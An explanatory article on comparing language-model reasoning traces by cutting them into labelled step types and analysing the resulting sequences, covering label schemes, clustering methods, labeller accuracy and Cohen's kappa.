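# Comparing LLM Reasoning Traces as Sequences of Step Types

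## What it means to compare reasoning by structure

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models now write out intermediate work before they answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. In structural comparison, a researcher divides each trace into steps, labels each step by what it does (such as planning, calculating or checking), and compares the sequences of labels instead of the texts. These sequences can match for traces about unrelated problems and differ for traces with nearly the same wording. Many of the labels come from research on how students solve mathematics problems, which predates the models by decades.

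### Reasoning models and why their traces vary

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose traces anyone can read. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more like them. For *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 15 models to the same 100 olympiad-level problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 9,250 tokens per problem, compared with 690 for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. Some developers hide the trace and show only the final response, so a comparison that includes their models has much less text to work with.

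A model given the same question twice will usually write two different traces. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Under random sampling, the software draws one token according to these probabilities. That token becomes part of the input for the next draw, so a different word near the start can change everything after it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which changing a single opening token, such as "Okay", "Let" or "To", led to large differences in the length, structure and accuracy of the reasoning on the same questions.

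*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that this variation persists in practice even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order changes with the number of processors and with how many questions the machine handles at once. The effect is usually harmless, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen. In one of the paper's examples, "know" led "have" by about six percentage points in one run, while "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another, and the two texts differed from that token on.

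Hardware and batch settings can greatly change the length of a model's answer. Yuan and colleagues ran a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 under 12 such settings, on problems from a 2024 school mathematics competition. The standard deviation of answer length across settings, averaged over the problems, was roughly 9,200 tokens with 16-bit numbers in the BF16 format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

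A single trace is therefore weak evidence about a model. *Thought Branches* (2025) makes the general argument that a reasoning model draws from a distribution of possible traces, and that researchers should study that distribution. This requires comparing hundreds of texts that are all worded differently, so researchers need a description that stays the same when the wording changes.

### Three short traces

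The invented traces below show what such a description might look like. The egg trace and the answer-first trace are for the same problem (how many eggs are in 7 boxes of 12?). The money trace is for a different one (Maria has £50 and spends £18; how much is left?).

| Step | Egg trace | Money trace | Answer-first trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question asks how many eggs fill 7 boxes of 12. (*read*) | Maria starts with £50 and spends £18; we need what remains. (*read*) | The question asks how many eggs fill 7 boxes of 12. (*read*) |
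| 2 | I will multiply the two numbers. (*plan*) | Subtraction should work here. (*plan*) | The answer is 84 eggs. (*answer*) |
| 3 | 7 × 12 = 84. (*calculate*) | 50 − 18 = 32. (*calculate*) | I will multiply the two numbers to check. (*plan*) |
| 4 | Dividing 84 by 12 gives 7, so the product holds. (*check*) | Adding back: 32 + 18 = 50, as required. (*check*) | 7 × 12 = 84, so the answer holds. (*check*) |
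| 5 | The answer is 84 eggs. (*answer*) | Maria keeps £32. (*answer*) | |
| Label sequence | R P C K A | R P C K A | R A P K |

The egg trace and the money trace have no words or numbers in common, yet both follow the sequence read, plan, calculate, check, answer. The answer-first trace shares 21 of its 23 distinct words and numbers with the egg trace, but its sequence is read, answer, plan, check. It states the answer, 84, before any written calculation, and the multiplication comes afterwards as a check.

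The line "7 × 12 = 84" appears in both traces about eggs, but what it does depends on what comes before it. In the egg trace, it produces the result, so it counts as a calculation. In the answer-first trace, the result has already been stated, so the line counts as a check. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses the term "functional operation" for what a span of reasoning does, and the labels are meant to capture this property.

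### Cutting and labelling

The abstraction consists of two operations. Cutting divides a trace *T* into consecutive steps *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ. Labelling then gives each step one step type from a fixed, finite label set Σ, taking the surrounding steps into account. Together they map the text to a string

*f*(*T*) = *ℓ*₁*ℓ*₂…*ℓ*ₙ, with every *ℓ*ᵢ in Σ.

In the toy example Σ has five members: R for read, P for plan, C for calculate, K for check and A for answer. Li and colleagues' labelling framework, ThinkARM, likewise assigns one letter to each step type in real traces, so each response becomes a string of letters. A researcher can then count letters, tabulate which letter tends to follow which, or align two strings and count the mismatches.

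The definition also allows labels that don't name problem-solving activities. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two operations to advice on personal and ethical dilemmas, labeling each step with the kind of value it appeals to, such as preventing harm or getting a practical task done.

The map *f* sends many texts to one string. Five step types allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different strings of five steps, whereas the number of possible five-sentence texts has no practical limit. Once two texts share a string, no measurement on the strings can distinguish them. The map removes details such as the eggs and the pounds on purpose, so that researchers can compare traces across problems. But it can also hide errors, since a trace with "7 × 12 = 82" in its third step could get the same string as the correct one.

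### What the usual measures miss

Researchers can compare models more easily by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, than by cutting and labelling traces. But accuracy doesn't distinguish between different ways of reaching a correct answer. The egg trace and the answer-first trace are both correct, so they get the same score. Accuracy can also rise during training while a model's solutions become less varied. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, trained a small model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its accuracy on a benchmark of olympiad problems rose from 15.2% to 27.8%, while the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem fell from 2.30 to 1.79, as judged by a language model that agreed with human labels 85% of the time.

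Accuracy cannot be measured on questions that have no right answer. Fang and colleagues chose such questions, for example about workplace disputes, and added irrelevant facts about the user to the prompt. They describe the resulting shift in reasoning as "invisible at the answer level" because the final advice often remains plausible either way.

A model's answer can also change while its reasoning text stays nearly the same. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared reasoning texts from cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. These texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. In one pair, both texts listed the same three facts about a person but reached opposite conclusions. Only GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. These results show that a changed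 answer is poor evidence of changed reasoning, but they don't establish whether the sequence of steps stayed the same, because they measure only the similarity of the texts.

Token count is the next easiest measure to compute, but it measures only how much a model wrote, not what the writing was for. In Li and colleagues' data, Gemini-2.0-Flash and o3-mini averaged similar totals, at 1,115 and 1,027 tokens per problem, but Gemini-2.0-Flash used 61% of its tokens to carry out calculations and 19% to analyse the problem, while o3-mini used 35% and 32%. (For o3-mini, these figures cover only the visible final answer, since OpenAI hides the trace.) In the study of flipped answers, relative length did not differ between the pairs that disagreed and the pairs that agreed.

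Measures of text similarity look more promising because they use the content. Word overlap counts shared words or short runs of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lee and colleagues tested both against human judgement. Their 17 annotators judged whether the solutions in each of 80 pairs, all correct, used the same underlying approach. The measures rated some pairs as similar that people judged different, and vice versa. Lee and colleagues attribute these disagreements to two causes.

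One cause is that correct solutions to a problem restate the same conditions, set up the same quantities and format the answer the same way. The median overlap in single words was 61.2%, and both measures were much worse at detecting different approaches on problems above that median. The other cause is paraphrase. Light rewording, such as turning *y* = *mx* + *b* into *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, was enough to make solutions with the same approach score as less similar than solutions with different approaches.

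In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness. For each of 100 problems, several methods each picked the two solutions they scored as most different, and a language model judged whether the two used different strategies. Comparing embeddings of the full texts succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 27% for a random choice. Summarising each solution as a list of steps and comparing the steps raised this to 53%, which still meant failing on nearly half the problems.

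*Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that embeddings capture meaning rather than surface form, so a paraphrase should score as similar and a real change of strategy as different. Its argument concerns short passages around the points where a model changes direction. Embeddings may well do better on those than on whole solutions, which share a lot of set-up, but the paraphrase test counts against the argument when it is applied to whole solutions. The measures that take little compute are also adequate for coarse contrasts. When Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions, every measure they tried could generally distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but the measures did worse at distinguishing two approaches from three.

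These experiments show that similarity of text is a poor measure of similarity of reasoning, but they don't prove that label sequences would do better at the same job. An "approach" in these experiments means something like algebra as opposed to geometry, and an algebraic and a geometric solution could both follow the sequence read, plan, calculate, check, answer. Label sequences capture a different aspect of reasoning, the order and proportion of activities, and they can do so across problems. An embedding would presumably place the egg trace and the money trace far apart simply because one is about eggs.

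### From think-aloud studies to model traces

The idea of coding problem solving as a sequence of activities comes from mathematics education. In 1945 George Pólya divided the work into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. He meant this as advice for solvers, and the phases were too broad for detailed analysis of what people do. In the 1985 book *Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alan Schoenfeld started from observation instead. He taped hundreds of hours of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems, and divided the sessions into stretches he called episodes: read, analyse, explore, plan, implement and verify. Schoenfeld later described the book's contribution as a framework for analysing why attempts at a problem succeed or fail.

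The order of the episodes mattered. Students often failed on problems they knew enough to solve, because they read the question and began exploring at once, without analysis or a plan. Neither a test of knowledge nor a mark for the final answer would have revealed this. In *Learning to Think Mathematically*, Schoenfeld (1992) discusses this side of problem solving as monitoring and control, meaning how solvers regulate their own work.

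Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* as the first study to apply Schoenfeld's episodes to the traces of reasoning models. Trained annotators labelled all 3,087 sentences in DeepSeek-R1's responses to 38 mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The researchers added a seventh type, monitor, to the six episodes for sentences such as "But wait, hold on." (The ThinkARM study later added an eighth, for stating the answer.) Excluding repeats of the same type, the most likely transitions were from reading to analysis, from planning to implementation and from exploration back to analysis.

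Li and colleagues interpret this pattern as strong alignment with human behaviour. That seems a little hasty, since they labelled no human transcripts on the same questions and inferred the similarity from what the theory predicts about people. The evidence is stronger for their practical result, that a scheme devised for students' speech can be applied sentence by sentence to a model's text.

### The questions behind the comparisons

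Once traces are strings, researchers can ask whether models reason in stable patterns. Li and colleagues start with this question in ThinkARM, then ask how the sequences differ between models that write long traces and models that answer directly, which patterns accompany correct answers, and which steps disappear when developers train a model to reason more briefly. Fang and colleagues hold the model and the question fixed and ask whether a prompt detail that should be irrelevant, such as the user's age or occupation, changes the sequence of steps. All of these questions need a baseline, because two runs under identical conditions will also differ, and a difference between conditions means little unless it exceeds that variation.

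## Choosing the unit of a step and the set of step types

The unit of a step and the set of step types have to be chosen together, because the length of a step determines whether one label can fit. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." The first half calculates a result, and the second half announces a check. A researcher who labels whole sentences has to ignore one half. Splitting the sentence at "but" solves the problem, as long as the label set has a suitable type for each half.

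### Where to cut

Paragraphs are the easiest unit to find automatically, because a program can split a trace at blank lines. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, start with these splits, then find the words that most often open a paragraph in a large collection of traces and use them as new cutting points. This makes the boundaries more consistent across traces with different formatting. But a paragraph often mixes several activities, and a single label captures only one of them.

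Sentences avoid much of this mixing. The earlier study of DeepSeek-R1's SAT answers labelled both paragraphs and sentences. For ThinkARM, Li and colleagues labelled only sentences, because a uniform unit is easier to count and compare across models. They call this choice a trade-off and don't claim sentences are the better unit.

The choice of unit changes what a label means. Suppose a model writes "Maybe small values will work" and then spends five sentences trying them. If the whole paragraph gets one label, it is exploration. Under ThinkARM's sentence-level rules, only the opening proposal is exploration, and the five sentences of calculation are implementation. DeepSeek-R1's 9% share of exploration in that study therefore measures how much text proposes ideas and excludes most of the work of trying them.

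In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also use the sentence as the default unit, but they split it when two clauses have different functions. Their eight types are planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. The sentence about *x* becomes reasoning followed by planning, because this set has no type for checking (the study records verification in the links between steps). ThinkARM's rules would label the planning clause, "I should double-check", as verify rather than planning.

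Another option is to start a new step at recurring phrases. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) starts a step at any sentence whose first three words are common across many traces, such as "wait let me", and continues it until the next such sentence. The whole step takes the label of its opening. In one of the paper's labelled traces, a step that opens with a substitution also contains the conclusion "So x=1 is a root", and both are labelled as stating facts. The method cannot place a boundary inside a sentence, so it would leave the sentence about *x* whole.

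A researcher can also let a language model choose the boundaries. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) does this because one piece of thinking may run over several sentences, and cutting at every full stop would break it up artificially. The drawback is that the boundaries then depend on the model that draws them. The researchers measured human agreement with the labels but not with the boundaries, which one researcher inspected in 50 samples.

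### Merging repeated labels

Cutting a trace into smaller steps changes the statistics of its sequence even when the text stays the same. Suppose the calculation in the egg trace had read "7 × 10 = 70, 7 × 2 = 14, and 70 + 14 = 84." If each sentence is a step, the trace is still read, plan, calculate, check, answer, or R P C K A. If each clause is a step, it becomes R P C C C K A. Two of the three calculations are then followed by another calculation, whereas the single calculation in the sentence version is followed by a check.

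A sequence of *n* steps in *m* unbroken runs of the same type has *n* − 1 transitions, of which *m* − 1 change the type and *n* − *m* repeat it. Each extra cut within a run raises *n* but not *m*, so it adds a same-type transition. Two groups that cut the same traces differently would therefore publish different transition matrices.

Merging adjacent equal labels removes this effect, so R P C C C K A becomes R P C K A again. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, compute their transition matrices on merged sequences. In their example, design, design, recall, design, test, test becomes design, recall, design, test. To measure how much a model stays with one activity, they also divide the number of steps before merging, *n*, by the number after, *m*, which here gives 6/4 = 1.5. Zhang and colleagues instead merge consecutive steps that don't branch,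 whatever those steps do.

Merging adjacent steps of the same type cannot undo a cut that exposes a new activity. Suppose a checking calculation follows the sentence about *x*. Cutting by clause and using *ReasoningFlow*'s types gives the sequence reasoning, planning, reasoning. Cutting by sentence and labeling the first sentence "reasoning" gives reasoning, reasoning, which merges into a single step and loses the decision to check.

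Merging also discards the length of each run, so one sentence of checking looks the same as forty in a row. This matters if some types come in long runs and others don't, as Lee, Queen and Zou found for stating facts and backtracking. It seems safest to use the full sequence to measure how much of each activity there is and the merged one to study order, which is roughly what Yin and colleagues do.

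### Label sets from theory

Li and colleagues wrote a guidebook that defines ThinkARM's eight Schoenfeld-based types for single sentences. The examples below are theirs, some of them shortened.

| Step type | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates what the problem gives or asks, without inference | "The question asks us to find the value of x" |
| Analyse | Recalls theory or deduces a relationship with certainty, without concrete calculation | "According to the Pythagorean theorem…" |
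| Plan | Commits to a next step or a whole strategy | "Next, we will differentiate both sides" |
| Implement | Carries out the strategy by substituting, calculating, constructing or listing cases | "Substituting x = 3 into the equation, we get…" |
| Explore | Suggests an idea tentatively, without committing to it | "Maybe we can try substituting different values for x" |
| Verify | Judges whether a result or method is correct or suitable | "Let me double-check my calculations" |
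| Monitor | Marks a pause, hesitation or shift, with no problem content | "Wait." |
| Answer | States a final or provisional answer to the given problem | "Therefore, the answer is 24." |

Much of the guidebook explains how to distinguish similar step types. A bare "Wait" is labelled *monitor*, but "Wait, the problem says…" is labelled *read* because it has content. An intermediate value is *implement*, and only a reply to the question itself is *answer*. The definitions of *analyse* and *implement* overlap, since the first includes introducing symbols and the second includes setting up notation, so a sentence that begins "Let's denote" could get either label.

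Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, needed labels for a narrower question. They trained two small models in the same way on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model ended at about 60% accuracy and the other at 30%, and the researchers wanted to know what the better learner had been doing differently. They looked for four behaviours:

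- Verification checks intermediate results ("Let's verify this result by…").
- Backtracking explicitly drops an approach after an error ("This approach won't work because…").
- Subgoal setting breaks the problem into smaller parts ("To solve this, we first need to…").
- Backward chaining reasons from the goal to the inputs ("To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by…").

Gandhi and colleagues picked these behaviours because they depart from the usual linear reasoning of language models and are easy to recognise in text. They note that the set is not exhaustive. An ordinary forward calculation has no label, so the set is fine for counting how often a model backtracks but not for labelling every step.

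*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) adds forward reasoning and "other" to the four behaviours, so that a labeller can give every step exactly one type. Its instructions also separate types that tend to occur together. If a model checks a result, finds it wrong and changes course, the check is verification and the change of course is backtracking. Rewriting an expression is forward reasoning, whereas working out from the goal what a variable must satisfy is backward chaining.

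All these definitions rely on explicit wording, which a model can stop using. Late in training, the model that was better at Countdown no longer wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". It tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A labeller would count fewer verifications, although the model was arguably still testing the combinations.

Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of thinking from education research, provides a third theoretical set. In the version Zoumpoulidi and colleagues use, remembering means retrieving known information, and understanding means constructing meaning, for instance by interpreting or summarising. Applying means carrying out a procedure, and analysing means breaking material into parts and working out how they relate. Evaluating means judging something against criteria, and creating means putting elements together into a new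 whole.

These levels describe the kind of thinking in a step, while Schoenfeld's episodes describe its place in solving the problem, so the two sets group the same text differently. For example, repeating the question word for word is remembering and paraphrasing it is understanding, but both are reading in Schoenfeld's scheme. Recalling a theorem is remembering too, just like repeating the question, but in Schoenfeld's scheme it is analysis rather than reading.

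Li and colleagues object that Bloom's hierarchy misses the iterative nature of mathematical problem solving. This is partly valid as a criticism of the taxonomy as a theory of how people solve problems, but it matters less for labelling, since a label sequence can return from evaluating to remembering. The top level, creating, seems a bigger problem. It made up less than 1% of steps in each of the seven models that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues examined, which they attribute to the nature of the benchmarks. Yet their definition of creating includes planning, and in ThinkARM's data planning took up between 4% and 8% of the text of models with visible traces. Although the two studies used different problems, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' labeller presumably gave most plans a different label.

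### Label sets from comparing traces

A fixed set of step types can't capture behaviour that its designers didn't think of. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model write the set by comparing traces. Their method, LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), builds a new set for each pair of models on each benchmark.

The labeller, Llama-3.3-70B, starts with an empty list of features. It reads two traces for the same question, one from each model, under neutral code names such as "Omelet", so that it cannot use prior information about the models. It lists features that distinguish the two traces, each with a name, definition and example, then applies these features to traces for other questions. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of recording the result. The presence version records only whether a feature occurs anywhere in a trace. The count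 version labels every sentence, with "not in taxonomy" as an option, and records the frequencies.

A logistic regression, a classifier that gives each feature a weight, then learns to predict which model wrote a trace. Whenever the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the labeller receives that pair with the correct model names and proposes more features. It then labels 40 more pairs using the longer list, and the classifier trains again. The process ends when the list has not changed for 20 consecutive rounds or the number of traces used reaches a fixed limit.

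Chen and colleagues applied this method to 24,444 traces from 12 models, covering mathematics, science and code. The classifier distinguished traces of the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) from those of the largest (32 billion) 80% to 93% of the time, and its accuracy fell as the models got closer in size. Some of the features it used would not appear in any general scheme. Seed-Coder, whose reasoning training used only code, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of the mathematics problems, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus kept checking whether its answer was in the required format.

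Across the comparisons of Qwen3 sizes, LOT's features beat the four behaviours of Gandhi and colleagues by 11.7% on average. But counting how often each feature occurs seems to matter at least as much as the choice of features. Chen and colleagues compared one model with five others on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The four fixed behaviours reached 70% to 93% accuracy with counts. LOT's features reached 55% to 75% when recorded only as present or absent, and 73% to 100% with counts. The test sets had only about 40 questions, so small gaps mean little, but the fixed set with counts beat LOT's open set without them in all five comparisons.

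The feature list is also fairly stable. Five runs on the same pair of models, each with a different random seed, produced 93 features, which fell into 17 groups by meaning. Most groups contained features from at least four runs, and only one group came from a single run. Some of this stability may come from the labeller's instructions, which give verification, backtracking, backward chaining and subgoal setting as examples, though they also say not to be limited to these. LOT therefore depends more on earlier theory than you would expect from its empty starting list.

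For each feature that distinguished a smaller Qwen3 model from the largest, Chen and colleagues then compared the odds of a correct GPQA answer in traces with and without it. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model checked solutions against the answer options, its odds of being correct were 2.78 times as high. Since easier questions could make both the checking and a correct answer more likely, they also changed the traces.

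Most models did not reliably begin their reasoning with a particular sentence when asked, so the researchers could not change how the models reasoned just by instructing them. Instead, each small model summarised its own trace paragraph by paragraph into a list of steps. It then edited the list, adding behaviours associated with correct answers and removing those associated with wrong ones, before expanding the list back into a full trace and answering the question from that. As a control, the researchers also had the models expand unedited summaries.

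The edits improved accuracy by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four small models, averaged over ten runs. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with the edited traces than with its original ones, because summarising alone hurt it badly. It still did better with the edited traces than with the unedited expansions. The control makes it credible that the edits themselves helped. But each edit applied many features together, and a model that adds a step such as "check that the method applies" also has to write new content for it. The experiment therefore can't show which feature helped, or whether a step's type mattered apart from its content.

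LOT has two further limits as a source of step types. It stops once it can distinguish two models, so it may miss other real differences between them. Also, many of its features, such as circular reasoning or inconsistent use of scientific principles, are judgements about a long stretch of text, so they are awkward labels for a single step.

### Label sets from clustering

Clustering goes further in removing the researcher's categories, because an algorithm groups the steps before anyone names the groups. Lee, Queen and Zou applied it to 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks, using only the way sentences begin:

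1. They took the first three words of every sentence, in lower case.
2. They kept an opening only if it passed three filters. It had to occur in at least 100 traces and in at least three of the benchmarks, and all three words had to be among the 2,000 most common in the collection. The last filter removes openings such as "the double bond", which are frequent in chemistry but reveal nothing about the role of a step. This left 5,464 openings.
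3. A small language model turned each opening into an embedding, so that "let me think" and "let me verify" get different positions despite their shared start.
4. The K-means algorithm sorted the embeddings into *K* groups. It places *K* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.
5. To choose *K*, they ran the algorithm for every value from 6 to 11 and had another language model sort unseen steps into the resulting groups. Agreement by kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was highest for seven groups, at 0.693. Nine groups came second, at 0.648.

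A language model then named the groups from their most common openings and a few examples. The seven types are initiating ("let me think"), grounding ("the question is"), inferring ("so the answer"), hypothesizing ("alternatively perhaps"), qualifying ("but the problem"), backtracking ("wait let me") and constraining ("now we need"). Labelling a new trace takes less than a millisecond because a program only looks up each opening in a dictionary.

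A language model's judgement determined the number of groups and their names, although Lee, Queen and Zou call the method free of annotation. Seven groups had only a modest lead over nine, and another judge might have produced a different number. The set has no type for checking, and "let me check" and "let me verify" are classed as initiating, along with "let me think".

The bigger weakness is that each step's label depends on only three words. In one published trace, the sentence "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" is labelled as qualifying, the type for caveats and complications. An earlier deduction that also starts with "Therefore" is labelled as hypothesizing, though both sentences are firm conclusions. Such errors may average out over thousands of traces, but they make the labels a poor guide to any single trace.

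Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cluster the model's internal numbers instead of its words. They cut each trace at explicit markers in the text. For step *t*, they collect the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token, as the rows of a matrix *X*ₜ. They then compute

*G*ₜ = *G*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜᵀ*X*ₜ

and describe the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of *G*ₜ, which measure how strongly the token vectors so far point along their main directions. K-means sorts these descriptions into five groups, and the researchers read the steps in each group and name it. On questions about social situations, they arrived at names such as problem framing, option analysis and answer synthesis.

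The running sum makes these groups hard to interpret. Adding *X*ₜᵀ*X*ₜ cannot lower an eigenvalue, so all 64 numbers rise or stay level from step to step, whatever the step does. Groups built from them will tend to separate early steps from late ones. Yu and colleagues take the groups' typical positions as support for the names they chose, but the method would produce some of that order even if the steps had no distinct functions. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on models that run only on their developers' servers.

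### When labels should carry subject matter

The filters in *ReasonOps* remove subject matter so that the types work for any topic, but some questions depend on that subject matter. Yin and colleagues studied how models write, debug and translate programs, using eight types made for code: problem understanding, solution design, implementation planning, code construction, verification and validation, knowledge retrieval, meta-reasoning and auxiliary statements. Solution design and implementation planning would probably both count as plan in ThinkARM. The difference matters to a programmer because the choice of an algorithm comes before the details of the code, and a model that keeps going back from the details to the algorithm may be struggling with the task.

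The need for step types that record a model's values is stronger in advice on personal dilemmas. A model could state the problem, weigh the options and recommend one in the same order for every user, while appealing to safety for one user and to getting the job done for another. Labels such as plan and check would not show this difference, but the value labels in DRIFTLENS can.

Subject matter is useful in step labels only when all the traces come from the same field and are expected to differ in what their steps are about. Otherwise it interferes with the comparison. For example, a "code construction" type will perfectly separate programming traces from essays, but this shows only that the tasks were different.

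### One trace under two schemes

The invented trace below answers the question "How long is the diagonal of a rectangle with sides 6 and 8?" The labels follow the ThinkARM and Bloom definitions.

| Sentence | ThinkARM | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the diagonal of a rectangle with sides 6 and 8? | Read | Remember |
| In other words, how far apart are opposite corners? | Read | Understand |
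| In a right triangle, a² + b² = c². | Analyse | Remember |
| 6² + 8² = 100, so c = 10. | Implement | Apply |
| Wait. | Monitor | Evaluate (one step with the next sentence) |
| The diagonal must be longer than 8 and shorter than 14, and 10 is. | Verify | Evaluate |
| The answer is 10. | Answer | Remember |

After merging, the ThinkARM sequence is *read, analyse, implement, monitor, verify, answer*. It shows that the model paused before checking, and where it committed to an answer. The Bloom sequence is *remember, understand, remember, apply, evaluate, remember*. It shows that the model reworded the question and recalled the theorem rather than deriving it. ThinkARM would label both recalling and deriving as *analyse*, and merging the two *read* steps removes any sign of the rewording. Bloom has no level for committing to an answer, so the last sentence is labelled *remember* because it repeats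 a result already in the trace. Under the four behaviours of Gandhi and colleagues, only the check near the end would get a label.

### Choosing between label sets

The research question should come first, because it determines how much detail the labels need. Li and colleagues contrast their eight types with another group's scheme of 28 finer elements, which they consider better for identifying local behaviours but worse for showing the overall course of a solution. Finer labels also require more data. Eight types allow 64 different transitions and 28 types allow 784, so a trace of a few hundred steps would leave most of the larger transition matrix empty.

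Coverage is easy to test on a small sample by measuring the share of steps that fit none of the specific types. If every step must have a label, the set needs a catch-all such as "other" or "auxiliary" for these steps. A large share in the catch-all suggests that the set is wrong for the material. Without a catch-all, labellers force odd steps into the nearest type, which hides the problem.

Having two labellers label the same steps can reveal where types overlap. In ThinkARM's test, human annotators marked 1,407 sentences as analyse, and GPT-5 labelled 225 of these as implement, by far its most common confusion. Any finding that depends on the balance between those two types is therefore suspect, while one about read or answer is more reliable. A researcher who can't define the two types more clearly can merge them and check whether the finding still holds.

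Rare step types need a lot of text to study. The Bloom study's sample of traces averaged about 16 steps, and creating made up 0.2% of DeepSeek-R1's steps. At that rate, it would appear in roughly one in 30 traces, too rarely to analyze which steps come before or after it. A rare type can still be worth keeping. Monitor makes up at most about 2% of the text in ThinkARM's open reasoning models, partly because its sentences are so short, but it marks where a model hesitates.

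Whether a set of step types will work in a new field is the hardest property to judge from definitions alone. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues applied their types to mathematics, science and debates on statements such as "We should prohibit flag burning." ThinkARM labels a sentence as implement rather than analyse if it contains concrete calculation. An argument about flag burning has none, so nearly all of it would be labelled analyse. Types based on common sentence openings avoid this problem but may not carry over to other languages, since Lee, Queen and Zou built theirs from English traces and have not tested them in any other language. Before using a set in a new field, a researcher should label a few traces by hand to see which types go unused and which cover nearly every step.

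## Labelling the steps and testing the labels

A researcher can label a few traces by hand, but the ThinkARM collection contains 410,991 sentences. At that scale, a language model usually assigns the labels, and people label a much smaller set to test the model's labels.

### From a guide to a labelled collection

Li and colleagues followed the now usual procedure. After writing their guidebook, they labelled by hand every sentence of the models' responses to nine of their 100 problems. Four candidate models then labelled the same sentences. Each candidate received the guidebook, the question, the preceding text and the labels it had given so far, and it had to justify every new label. GPT-5 matched the human labels most often, at 86.3%, so the researchers used it to label the whole collection.

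The margin was tiny. GPT-4.1 reached 86.1%, a difference of 18 sentences, ahead of two Gemini models at 82.9% and 80.9%. (Li and colleagues give the size of the test set as 7,067 sentences, but their error tables, which count every combination of human label and model label, add up to 7,799. The tables reproduce the accuracy figures, so the larger number is probably correct.)

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 make different errors, though. Of the 1,148 sentences that the human annotators labelled as verify, GPT-5 found 87% and GPT-4.1 only 68%. Including false positives, GPT-5 labelled 16% of all sentences as verify and GPT-4.1 labelled 11%, compared with 15% for the human annotators. A study of checking would therefore get quite different results from the two models, even though their overall accuracy is similar. It makes more sense to choose a labeller by its accuracy on the types that matter to the research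 question.

Large models also label steps slowly. In *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) wanted to label steps while a model was still writing, so that they could stop it after a set number of checks. GPT-4o-mini took almost a second per step, so they used its labels to train small, fast classifiers, one for each step type.

Their results show how an average can hide poor performance on a rare type. "Heuristics" made up less than 1.5% of the labels, so a classifier that never assigned it would be right more than 98% of the time. The F1 score is a better measure, combining the share of a type's steps that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that type that are correct. With every step weighted equally, the classifiers generally scored between 0.88 and 0.99. When its scores on heuristics and on all other steps were weighted equally, the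 heuristics classifier averaged 0.69. Its score on the other steps must have been close to 1, so its score on heuristics must have been roughly 0.4.

### Agreement and chance

Two labellers can agree by luck, especially if both use one type most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of steps on which the two labellers agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance.

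Suppose two people sort 100 steps into checks and other steps:

| | Second person: check | Second person: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: check | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First person: other | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 steps. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each person had marked half the steps as checks and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. The low kappa is a useful warning because most of the agreement comes from the most common type, and the two people agree on only five of the ten steps that each marked as checks.

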